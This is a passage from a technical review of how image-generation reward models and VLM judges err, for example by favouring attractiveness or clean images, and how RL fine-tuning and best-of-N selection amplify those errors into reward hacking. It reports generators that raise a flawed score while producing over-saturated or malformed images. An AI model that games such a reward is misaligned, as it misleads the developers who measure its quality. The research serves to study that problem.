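HPSv3 also favors clean images over photographs with deliberate imperfections, even when the prompt describes the photograph and its style. Guo and colleagues compared 2,928 photographs in which blur, grain or harsh exposure seemed deliberate with clean generated images of the same subjects. HPSv3 scored the clean images 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 15.

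HPSv3 also gave about 10,000 paintings an average score of 5.86, below most of the recent generators on its leaderboard. BLIP matched the paintings to their captions almost perfectly, so the subjects were recognisable. But the leaderboard comparison uses different prompts for the paintings and the generators, so it is weaker evidence than the results for the edited faces.

Guo and colleagues found the same bias in DanceFlux, a version of the generator FLUX.1-dev fine-tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP. On prompts for angry faces, BLIP gave DanceFlux's images an average score of 0.27 for showing anger, compared with 0.51 for FLUX.1-dev's. On prompts for happy faces, DanceFlux scored higher, with 0.61 compared with 0.50 for FLUX.1-dev.

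### Do scorers penalise detail?

Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, describe an error that runs in a different direction. They argue that scorers built on CLIP and BLIP give richly detailed images too little credit, because a short prompt mentions few of the details. They approximate CLIP's score for an image $v$ and a text $t$ as

$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t)+I(v\mid t)\big)}}$$

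Here $I(t)$ is the information in the text, $I(v;t)$ is the information that text and image share, and $I(v\mid t)$ is the rest of the information in the image. Suppose the prompt contains 4 units of information and two images both show all of it. A plain image with 5 further units scores $4/\sqrt{4\cdot 9}$, or 0.67, while a detailed one with 12 further units scores $4/\sqrt{4\cdot 16}$, or 0.50. The formula is an analogy for what CLIP does and isn't derived from its calculation, so the claim needs experimental support.

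Ba and colleagues had a language model expand 360,000 Pick-a-Pic prompts and gave the expanded prompts to newer image generators. They then measured how often each scorer rated the new, more detailed image above the one a Pick-a-Pic user had originally chosen. The rate was close to chance for CLIP (53%) and higher for ImageReward (58%), HPSv2 (72%) and PickScore (75%). These results hardly suggest that scorers generally penalize detail.

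It is also unclear how often the detailed image should win. Ba and colleagues labelled it the best of each group by design, without asking people to compare the images. Their scorers, trained on this ordering, reproduced it with 100% accuracy. On pairs that Pick-a-Pic's users had judged, those scorers predicted about 65% of the choices, compared with 75% for PickScore.

Comparing images from a single generator is more informative because it removes the difference between old and new generators. Ba and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo to generate images from both the short and the expanded prompts. The expanded prompts lowered CLIP's average score from 0.340 to 0.326 and PickScore's from 22.034 to 22.012. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a PickScore difference of 0.022 moves the predicted win rate from 50% to only about 50.5%. The detail bias is plausible for plain CLIP, but in PickScore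 it looks negligible on average.

Ten annotators preferred images from a generator tuned on Ba and colleagues' image-only scorer to those from one tuned on PickScore in 62% of comparisons. However, the two sets of images differed in more than detail, as Ba and colleagues report that the PickScore version also distorted colours and style.

### How people and VLMs weigh an image's qualities

A judge can agree with people about which image is better but weigh the images' qualities differently. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, asked more than 40 AI researchers to compare pairs of generated images. One person judged each pair overall and separately on aesthetics, artefacts, anatomy, composition, style and the presence of the requested objects. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then assessed the same pairs.

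People's overall verdicts correlated strongly with every quality except the presence of the requested objects, but Claude's also correlated strongly with their presence. Aesthetics played a large role in the overall verdicts of Claude, GPT-4o and people. GPT-4o's verdicts on the separate qualities were largely unrelated, whereas people's were often positively correlated.

These correlations don't show what caused a verdict. If most images in the sample contained the right objects, that quality could seldom decide a comparison, even for people who care about it. Someone who likes an image overall may also give it better marks for everything, much as participants in the face study ranked trustworthy-looking faces higher. GPT-4o's weaker correlations may therefore mean that it misses how the qualities relate, or that an overall impression influences its marks less than it influences people's.

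Parthasarathy and colleagues also tested some qualities separately, using images with known answers. For anatomy, they rendered figures from a 3D model of a human body and bent the joints of half of them in impossible ways. For composition, they asked the judge to check whether one household object was in the stated direction from another.

| Judge | Anatomy | Composition | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
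| Human evaluator | 78.2% | 99% | 79% |
| Best model fine-tuned for the task | 57.6% | 91.2% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 51.6% | 75.2% | 61.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.0% | 71.0% | 60.4% |

Both commercial models did little better than guessing when they judged anatomy. They often labelled a normal but energetic pose, such as running or kicking a ball, as impossible. Asking for the joint angles first did not help, because the models gave reasonable angles and then drew the wrong conclusion from them. Both models date from 2024, so newer VLMs may do better. The test also used plain rendered figures, which differ from the bodies in ordinary generated images.

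### Is the judge wrong, or the preference?

A scorer that rewards beauty may be predicting people's choices correctly, as Guo and colleagues accept about the scorers they criticise. They don't consider HPSv3's behaviour a technical failure, because its developers set out to model general taste. They object to that goal because an average taste can override what a particular user asked for. It may also be the taste of a fairly narrow group. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the LAION predictor and concluded that it reflects "imperial, realist, and male aesthetic sensibilities".

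Better training data or a stronger network can help a judge that mispredicts people's preferences, but more votes of the same kind won't remove a preference that the voters share.

To distinguish a judge's own errors from biases it learned from people, a study needs people's choices on the same images and a standard that doesn't depend on their taste. In the anatomy test, the joint angles determine the correct answer, and people usually find it while the VLMs don't, so the error comes from the judges. In the face study, people who had to rank real photographs by fidelity still favoured attractive faces, and most preference scorers also reward attractiveness, so the scorers seem to have learned a human bias.

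Guo and colleagues' results are harder to classify because their human checkers decided which image fitted the prompt, not which one they preferred. HPSv3 is therefore wrong about prompt faithfulness, but it might still predict what people would choose. PickScore and HPSv2.1 both started from CLIP, yet PickScore picked the fitting image in 85% of pairs and HPSv2.1 in 57%. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, whose users judged images for their own prompts, while HPSv2.1 may have learned HPDv2's rule of putting attractiveness ahead of faithfulness.

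The test with unattractive faces could settle the question for one case, but Mannering and colleagues did not show people the faces from before and after the adjustment. A person who typed "unattractive face" would probably choose the unadjusted face, while an annotator following HPDv2's rule might choose the adjusted one. HPSv2.1 would then match the annotator's preference but not the user's, and a developer who wanted to serve the user would have to change the question that annotators answer.

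## How does fine-tuning carry a judge's error into the generator?

HPSv2.1 gives higher scores to attractive faces, but this affects a generator only if someone trains it on those scores. The size of the effect depends on which information from the judge the training algorithm uses and how far it allows the generator to move from the base model.

| Kind of training | Methods | What it takes from the judge |
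|---|---|---|
| Gradients passed through the judge | ReFL, DRaFT, AlignProp | How the score would change if the pixels changed slightly |
| Policy gradients | DDPO, DPOK, Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO | A score for each finished image |
| Weighted training on the generator's own images | DiffusionNFT | A score for each finished image, converted to a weight from 0 to 1 |
| Training on labelled pairs | Diffusion-DPO | Nothing, unless a judge supplies the labels |

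### Gradients passed through the judge

A scorer such as PickScore is a neural network, so calculus gives the effect of every pixel on its score. ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp join the generator and the judge into one long calculation that runs from the starting noise to the score, and adjust the generator's weights in the direction that raises the score. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, write the shared objective as

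$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,r\big(x_0(x_1,c;\theta),\,c\big)\big]$$

where $x_1$ is the starting noise and $x_0(x_1,c;\theta)$ is the image the generator makes from it. By the chain rule, the update is a product of two factors:

$$\nabla_\theta r = \Big(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x_0} r(x_0,c)$$

Only the second factor comes from the judge, and it is a slope. If a judge gives every picture of a cat 5 points too many, the slope at a picture of a cat stays the same, and so does the training. But an error too small to matter in a comparison can dominate the slope if it changes quickly from one image to the next. Suppose that along some direction in pixel space, with position $u$, the judge's error is

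$$e(u) = 0.01\,\sin(100u)$$

The error never exceeds 0.01 points, so under the Bradley–Terry model it changes the win probability in an even match by at most half a percentage point. But its slope reaches $0.01\times 100 = 1$ point per unit. If true quality falls by 0.5 points per unit in that direction, the score can still rise, and training then moves the generator that way. The score rises by only about 0.01 points in one such direction before the error turns down again. But an image can change in an enormous number of directions, and if the errors in 1,000 of them add up, the score rises by 10 points with hardly any visible change.

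Kim and Sim compare this to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to the pixels make a classifier give the wrong answer. They measure how steep the judge's scores are around an image:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x) - \min_{\|\epsilon\|<\rho} r(x+\epsilon)\Big]$$

Steepness is the largest drop in score that a small change $\epsilon$ could cause. In one experiment, it was tracked while Stable Diffusion 1.5 was fine-tuned on HPSv2 with a version of DRaFT. When steepness was higher, the images scored lower with PickScore (a correlation of −0.80) and with ImageReward (−0.67), the two judges that stood in for people. But many things change together during a training run, so these correlations don't show that steepness caused the decline.

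Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *DiffusionNFT* that gradient-based training needs a differentiable reward, which rules out an object detector with fixed pass/fail rules. They add that high memory use and exploding gradients confine this training to the late, low-noise steps, which mostly affect texture. It therefore probably passes on a judge's errors about texture and colour more readily than errors about where things are.

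### Policy gradients over the drawing steps

Policy gradient methods need only the judge's score. DDPO and DPOK applied them to diffusion models in 2023, and *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to flow-matching models. Following DDPO, *Flow-GRPO* treats image generation as a series of decisions. At each step, the generator uses the prompt, the time and the current noisy image to choose the next, slightly cleaner image. The judge scores only the final image.

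The method needs randomness, because training compares what happened after different decisions. A flow-matching generator has none after the starting noise, so Liu and colleagues add some to each step. They adjust the rest of the step so that, in theory, the overall distribution of images stays the same at every noise level. In simplified notation, a step becomes

$$x_{\text{next}} = \mu_\theta(x_t,t,c) + s_t\,\epsilon$$

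where $\mu_\theta$ is the generator's predicted average, $\epsilon$ is fresh noise and $s_t$ sets its size. The probability of a step now has a simple formula, and raising it means moving $\mu_\theta$ toward the image that the noise happened to produce.

The generator makes a group of $G$ images for one prompt. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method first developed for language models, then converts each score $r_i$ into an advantage:

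$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update makes every step of an image more likely if the image's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that the advantage is the same for every step of an image. The method therefore has no direct way to identify which step earned the score. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes this difficulty as severe.

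Suppose a judge overrates blurred backgrounds, and one image scores well because the noise in the third of ten steps led to a blur. The update reinforces the noise in all ten steps. Over many images, noise unrelated to the blur points in every direction and largely cancels out, so the updates mainly reinforce the noise that led to blurring. The judge's error can therefore affect any step that influences the blur, including early steps that gradient-based training leaves alone.

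The full objective of Flow-GRPO is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_t^i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t^i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big)\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, and $\rho_t^i$ is the probability of a step under the current generator divided by its probability under the version that drew the image. Once this ratio rises above $1+\varepsilon$ for a positive advantage, or falls below $1-\varepsilon$ for a negative one, the clip removes any further gain. Clipping slows the judge's error from reaching the generator but doesn't stop it, because a new batch of overrated images will have positive advantages again. If the images always come from the current generator, the ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect. GRPO is then an ordinary policy gradient with a KL penalty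 (*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, 2026). For these random steps, the penalty is easy to compute because it is proportional to the squared distance between the generator's velocity and the base model's.

*DanceGRPO* (2025) applies GRPO to both diffusion and flow-matching models. In both cases, training pushes the generator toward images the judge scores highly, even when those scores are wrong. Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval accuracy from 63% to 95% using rewards from the benchmark's own object detector.

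Liu and colleagues also train on images drawn in 10 steps, although users get images drawn in 40. This made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward, but it means the judge scores rougher images than users will receive. If the judge misjudges rough images in a consistent way, that error can influence training, and a test on 40-step images would not detect it.

### How the KL penalty limits an error

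The ideal result of this training has an exact formula. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, use the same trade-off for a single prompt:

$$\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_p[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

To solve it, define a candidate distribution $p^*$, with $Z$ chosen so that its probabilities add up to 1:

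$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Rearranging gives $r(x) = \beta\log\big(p^*(x)/p_{\text{ref}}(x)\big) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this for the score turns the objective into

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the best generator under this objective. Its probability for each image is the base model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the common factor $1/Z$.

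Now write the score as true quality plus error, $r = q + d$. The formula becomes

$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{q(x)/\beta}\,e^{d(x)/\beta}$$

An error of $d$ therefore multiplies an image's relative weight by $e^{d/\beta}$. Suppose 1% of the base model's images for a prompt share a flaw, the judge overrates these images by 1 point, and all the images are otherwise equally good.

| Penalty weight β | Relative weight multiplied by | Share of flawed images after training |
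|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

For $\beta = 0.2$, the last column comes from

$$\frac{0.01\cdot 148.4}{0.01\cdot 148.4 + 0.99} \approx 0.60$$

The judge is equally wrong in every row. Reducing the penalty from 1 to 0.2 turns a rare flaw into the most common result.

The example assumes that the flaw is harmless. If flawed images are really 0.5 points worse and $\beta$ is 0.2, training on an accurate judge would cut their share from 1% to 0.08%. Training on the judge that overrates them by 1 point would instead raise it to 11%. Underrating a type of image makes it rarer. If 10% of the base model's images have muted colours and the judge scores them 1 point too low, only 0.07% of the trained generator's images will have them.

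Random errors are less harmful, but they can still bias the generator if their spread differs between kinds of image. If the errors vary from image to image, average zero and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the average multiplier is $e^{s^2/(2\beta^2)}$. Kinds of image with the same $s$ get the same multiplier, so the errors don't favour any of them. But if $\beta = 0.2$, a kind with $s = 0.4$ gets a multiplier of 7.4 and one with $s = 0.2$ gets 1.6. The trained generator then favours the kind that the judge scores more erratically, although the judge doesn't overrate it on average. This requires a generator that can raise the probability of individual images the judge happens to overrate. A real network changes the probabilities of similar images together, so the actual effect should be smaller.

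The derivation assumes that the generator can represent any distribution of images, that training reaches the optimum, and that the penalty applies to the finished images. Flow-GRPO instead penalises each step of generation. Under the first two assumptions, the same formula then holds separately for each starting noise, because training can't change how often each starting noise occurs. The result also depends on the base model. If the base model never produces a certain flaw, the ideal generator never does either, because the formula multiplies a probability of zero. Actual training may still introduce the flaw, since changing the network's weights also affects images the judge has never scored.

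The shared objective of ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp, as Kim and Sim write it, has no KL penalty, which corresponds to $\beta = 0$. The best generator under this objective produces only the top-scoring image for each prompt, and even a tiny error in the judge's scores can change which image that is. In practice, training stops before the generator reaches that point. Liu and colleagues saw a tendency in this direction when they trained on PickScore without the penalty, as different starting noise led to nearly identical images.

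### Illusory advantages

The formula for $p^*$ uses the judge's scores directly, but GRPO first divides them by the spread within each group. This can make a tiny difference count as much as a large one:

| Scores of four images | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.112 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.300, 0.301, 0.302, 0.303 | 0.00112 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

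Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an illusory advantage. Sun and colleagues give a similar example with CLIP scores. It arises because dividing by the standard deviation makes the squared advantages in a group average 1 whatever the scores were, unless the scores are all equal, in which case every advantage is zero. Four almost equally good images therefore lead to an update of about the same size as four images of very different quality.

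Random gaps mostly cancel out over many prompts, but a small, consistent bias doesn't. Suppose a judge gives dark images an undeserved 0.002 points. In a group with two dark images and two otherwise equal bright ones, the scores might be 0.302, 0.302, 0.300 and 0.300, giving advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. If two images in another group score 0.2 lower than the other two because they lack an object from the prompt, their advantages are also −1, so the update gives the bonus for darkness as much weight as the missing object.

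Normalisation also changes the KL penalty. With the group's standard deviation $\sigma$ held constant, the objective becomes

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r]}{\sigma} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\sigma\,\mathrm{KL}\Big)$$

so the effective penalty weight for that prompt is $\beta\sigma$. An error of $d$ then multiplies an image's relative weight by $e^{d/(\beta\sigma)}$. With $\beta = 1$, an error of 0.002 gives a factor of 1.02 for the first group in the table and 6.0 for the second. The penalty becomes weakest for the prompts on which the judge can barely tell the images apart. This calculation is only a snapshot, because the spread changes as the generator does. Wang and colleagues likewise treat it as constant when they show that the size of the gradient is proportional to $1/\sigma$.

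A judge may use a narrow range of scores and still rank images reliably, in which case dividing by the spread usefully corrects for its scale. Whether a small gap between scores is noise depends on its size compared with the judge's errors. An error standard deviation of 0.001 would be about 1% of the spread in the first group and about 90% in the second.

Wang and colleagues found that training on HPSv2 went wrong sooner than training on UnifiedReward, and that HPSv2's scores within a group lay closer together. This fits their explanation, but the two judges differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence that the narrower spread was responsible. Their remedy replaces scores with pairwise win rates, but this doesn't always remove the effect. If a judge's pairwise choices among four images form a consistent ranking, the win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and normalising them gives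 the same advantages as in the table.

How much this matters in Flow-GRPO also depends on the code. The published formula divides by the group's standard deviation, but *CANDOR* (2026) reports that the implementation divides by the whole batch's standard deviation. If the two groups in the table made up a batch, the advantages would be ±1.80 and ±0.60 in the first group and only ±0.018 and ±0.006 in the second, so the near ties would have very little influence.

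Dividing by the batch's standard deviation has a drawback with Bradley–Terry judges, because their scores aren't comparable between prompts. If one prompt's scores centre on 20 and another's on 25, the 5-point gap enlarges the standard deviation and shrinks every advantage, which acts like a stronger KL penalty.

Leaving out normalisation altogether may not work either. *GenRM-Flow* (2026) reports that a video generator trained on raw scores collapsed within about 250 steps, and attributes this to large differences in the scale of the scores. That experiment used a separate reward for each drawing step, so the result may not apply to a single score for a finished image. Sun and colleagues also stop dividing by the group's spread, but still divide by the batch's spread to stabilise training.

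### DiffusionNFT

DiffusionNFT avoids the probabilities of individual steps. The generator draws a group of images by any sampling method, and the judge scores them. Zheng and colleagues convert each score into a weight:

$$w = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{Z_c},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

The constant $Z_c$ sets the scale and can be the standard deviation of all the scores. An average image gets a weight of 0.5, a very good one 1 and a very bad one 0.

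Training then mixes each image with fresh noise, as in ordinary flow matching, and uses two predictions built from the generator's velocity $v_\theta$ and that of the version that drew the images, $v_{\text{old}}$:

$$v^+ = (1-\lambda)v_{\text{old}} + \lambda v_\theta, \qquad v^- = (1+\lambda)v_{\text{old}} - \lambda v_\theta$$

$$\mathcal{L} = w\,\|v^+ - v\|^2 + (1-w)\,\|v^- - v\|^2$$

Here $v$ is the correct velocity for the noisy image, and $\lambda$ is a constant. The first term pulls the generator toward the image. The second contains $v_\theta$ with the opposite sign, so it pushes the generator away.

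The place where a judge's error acts is easiest to find at the start of a round, when $v_\theta = v_{\text{old}}$. The derivative of the loss with respect to $v_\theta$ is then

$$2\lambda\,(2w-1)\,(v_\theta - v)$$

Apart from $\lambda$, this is the ordinary flow-matching gradient multiplied by $2w-1$, which is the clipped, normalised score. An overrated image gets a larger multiplier at every noise level. The clip limits the influence of a single image. If $Z_c$ is 0.1, overrating an average image by 0.05 raises its weight from 0.5 to 0.75, and overrating it by 0.1 or more raises it to 1.

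But the limit applies to one round, and the effects of successive rounds multiply. The loss published by Zheng and colleagues has no KL penalty. They show that images with positive feedback follow a distribution proportional to $w(x)\,p_{\text{old}}(x)$. When $\lambda = 1$ and the weights are close to 0.5, the ideal result of a round is approximately this distribution. Suppose again that 1% of images have a flaw and the judge overrates them by $0.2\,Z_c$. Their weight is about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the others, so the ratio of flawed to unflawed images grows by a factor of about 1.2 per round. After about 27 rounds, 60% of the images have the flaw. Real rounds move the generator only part of the way to the ideal result, so reaching 60% would take more of them.

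After $n$ rounds, the relative weight has grown by a factor of roughly $e^{nd/Z_c}$, so $Z_c/n$ replaces $\beta$. In this idealised calculation, stopping early and using a stronger KL penalty produce the same series of generators. Liu and colleagues found that the two are not equivalent in practice. With a well-chosen penalty, Flow-GRPO reached about the same reward as without one and preserved image quality better, though training took longer. The formula is therefore a guide to how errors grow but not a reliable prediction for a particular run.

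Zheng and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO in direct comparisons. A faster method presumably also trains the judge's errors into the generator sooner, so a number of training steps that is safe for one method may be too many for another.

Ban and colleagues fine-tuned with DiffusionNFT on several rewards, dividing each by its standard deviation over the batch before adding them. This puts the rewards on a common scale, but it can magnify errors in a reward that varies little. Their checklists have about 18 questions per prompt, so one wrong answer changes the share of "yes" answers by about 0.055. If that share has a standard deviation of 0.2 in a batch, the mistake moves the normalised reward by 0.28. If nearly every image passes nearly every question and the standard deviation is 0.05, the same mistake moves the normalised reward by 1.1.

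### Diffusion-DPO

Diffusion-DPO starts from the formula for $p^*$ and solves it for the score. For two images of the same prompt, $Z$ cancels:

$$r(x_w) - r(x_l) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x_w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_w)} - \beta\log\frac{p^*(x_l)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_l)}$$

Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss that depends only on the generator, the base model and the label. A diffusion model's exact probabilities take too much computation to calculate, so the method's loss approximates their logarithms with noise-prediction errors.

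If people supply the labels, their biases reach the generator directly. A judge can still influence the generator if a developer uses it to filter the preference pairs, as in FiFA.

A developer can also have a judge label pairs of generated images. If the label records only which image scored higher, an error matters only when it reverses the order. If one image is truly 0.3 points better, overrating the other by 0.2 leaves the label correct. Overrating it by 0.4 reverses the label, and overrating it by 4 does no further harm. But when two images are nearly equal, an error of 0.001 may be enough to reverse the label. As with illusory advantages, a judge's slight bonus for dark images can therefore decide the label of every close pair.

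Such labels also weaken the link between $\beta$ and the size of the change. If the judge labels the dark image as the winner every time, the loss keeps falling as the generator favors dark images more strongly. No finite preference minimizes the loss, so only the length of training and the limits of the network bound the change. If the developer instead draws each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability implied by the judge's scores, the ideal result is $p^*$ again, and an error of $d$ multiplies the relative weight by $e^{d/\beta}$.

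Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of image pairs, so the judge can mislabel only those images and can't favor a flaw that appears in none of them. GRPO and DiffusionNFT keep scoring new images from the generator as it changes. This gives useful feedback on the generator's current mistakes, but the judge also ends up scoring kinds of image that nobody tested it on.

### Errors selected by best-of-N

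Best-of-N selection leaves the generator unchanged but still favours images that the judge overrates. Suppose a generator draws 16 images for a prompt, and the judge scores each one $r = q + e$, where the true quality $q$ and the error $e$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The highest of 16 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the winning score averages $1.77\sqrt{2} \approx 2.50$. Because quality and error have equal variance, each accounts for half of a high score on average. The chosen image is about 1.25 standard deviations better than average, and the judge's error adds 1.25 to its score. With a perfect judge, the chosen image would be 1.77 standard deviations better than average.

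If the errors have standard deviation $\sigma_e$ and quality still has 1, the expected gains are

$$\text{quality: } \frac{1.77}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_e^2}}, \qquad \text{error: } \frac{1.77\,\sigma_e^2}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_e^2}}$$

Under the same assumptions, the judge picks the better of two random images with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi\arcsin\big(1/\sqrt{1+\sigma_e^2}\big)$. This connects the gains to pairwise accuracy:

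| Spread of the errors | Pairwise accuracy | Quality gained, best of 16 | Error in the winner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 75% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.79 | 3.16 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.56 | 5.03 |

On MMRB2, Gemini 3 Pro was about as accurate as the judge in the table's second row, and HPSv3 was about as accurate as the judge in the last row. The real gains from using them are probably larger than those rows show, because MMRB2 leaves out many easy pairs. Even the weakest judge in the table picks images that are better than average, but the scores it gives them greatly exaggerate the improvement, so a developer shouldn't use those scores to measure it.

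The result depends on the shape of the distributions. With normal distributions, drawing more images always increases the expected quality of the winner. A rare, badly overrated flaw can reverse this. If 1% of images have a flaw that makes the judge rank them first every time, the chance that a flawed image wins is

$$1 - 0.99^{N}$$

That is 15% for 16 images and 47% for 64.

Random errors have their full effect here because the developer keeps a single image, and its score includes the random error that helped it win. If the developer then trains the generator on the chosen images, errors specific to individual images give it no consistent pattern to learn, but features that the judge overrates across many images do. Suppose half of the variance in the judge's errors comes from such shared features, for example blurred backgrounds, and the other half is specific to each image. If quality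 and error have equal spreads, the winner of 16 images gets about 0.62 undeserved points from each source. The generator can learn to reproduce the 0.62 points from shared features by blurring more backgrounds, and the next round of selection starts from those images.

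## What happens to the images when a flawed judge is optimised for long?

The longer a generator trains on a judge's scores, the more the judge's errors shape its images. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, followed this with four different rewards. They trained Janus-Pro-1B, a small generator that builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model writes text, for about 3,000 steps. Each run used the same prompts and one of these rewards:

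- HPSv2
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are there
- ORM, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together

Throughout training they tracked these three scores and five others.

### Each reward raises its own kind of score

Training on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 and LAION aesthetic scores but lowered the scores for correct objects and prompt match. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM did the reverse. The combined reward gave steadier but smaller gains. Hong and colleagues plot only the first 1,200 steps of the HPSv2 run because the metrics began to collapse soon afterwards.

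PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward showed no consistent rise in any run. PickScore is the most informative because, like HPSv2, it predicts which image people will choose. If training on HPSv2 had produced images people like better, PickScore should have risen too.

The images changed in ways that fit the rewards. HPSv2 led to vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours, even when the Grounding DINO detector was added. Grounding DINO and ORM led to plain scenes with the object in the middle, which are presumably the easiest to check.

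GPT-4o's ratings make the results harder to interpret. GPT-4o scored the images for realism and for consistency with the prompt on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require some knowledge of the world. Hong and colleagues also trained a larger, 7-billion-parameter version of the generator.

| Reward used in training | Realism, 1B | Realism, 7B | Consistency, 1B | Consistency, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
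| None (base model) | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| HPSv2 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

By this measure, every reward improved the small generator, including HPSv2. HPSv2 and Grounding DINO each lowered the larger generator's realism when used alone. Perhaps the small generator was so poor at first that even a flawed reward could improve it, while the larger one had more realism to lose. But GPT-4o did little better than guessing when Parthasarathy and colleagues tested whether it could spot impossible anatomy, so it may have missed some of the damage here too.

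### Malformed objects

Under all four rewards, the trained generators drew malformed objects and bodies, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body with a bear's head.

To find out why no reward prevented this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. The images in each pair share a prompt, but only one has a visible structural fault. A judge gets half a point for a tie.

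| Judge | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |

With 202 pairs, chance can move an accuracy by about 7 points in either direction, so the results for HPSv2 and DeQA are consistent with guessing. The LAION score does slightly worse than guessing, so it may even favour flawed images. Because Hong and colleagues picked the pairs to show such faults, the figures don't measure how often these judges go wrong on ordinary images.

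Grounding DINO is about as accurate as HPSv2 but fails differently. It gave both images the same score in 71% of the pairs, presumably because a bent racket is still recognisable as a racket. In the 59 pairs where the scores differed, the clean image scored higher 46 times. The detector therefore mostly fails to penalise malformed objects, rather than rewarding them.

HPSv2 never gave two images the same score, so every comparison pushed the generator toward one of them. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", it gave the flawed image 29.0 and the clean one 22.7, a very large gap for this judge. Grounding DINO gave both images 0.9.

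It is less clear that training caused the malformed objects. Hong and colleagues built another judge, ArtifactReward, to detect them, and its scores did not rise meaningfully in any of the four runs. Training therefore failed to remove the faults, which a small generator like Janus-Pro-1B probably had from the start. This is still reward hacking in the sense used here, because the reward rose while this part of image quality did not improve.

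### Same votes, different faults

Yang and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the effect of the preference data from that of the network trained on it. They compared two reward models, DiT-Reward and HPSv3, which were trained on the same mixture of preference data. DiT-Reward is built on an image generator and HPSv3 on a VLM. They used each one as the reward model to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with Flow-GRPO, keeping the prompts, settings and KL penalty the same.

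Every 60 steps, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash rated images for 2,048 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. The table gives the base model's overall rating and the averages over 18 checkpoints, from step 60 to step 1,080.

| Generator | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.29 | 6.53 |
| Trained on HPSv3 | 7.18 | 6.61 |
| Trained on DiT-Reward | 7.41 | 7.02 |

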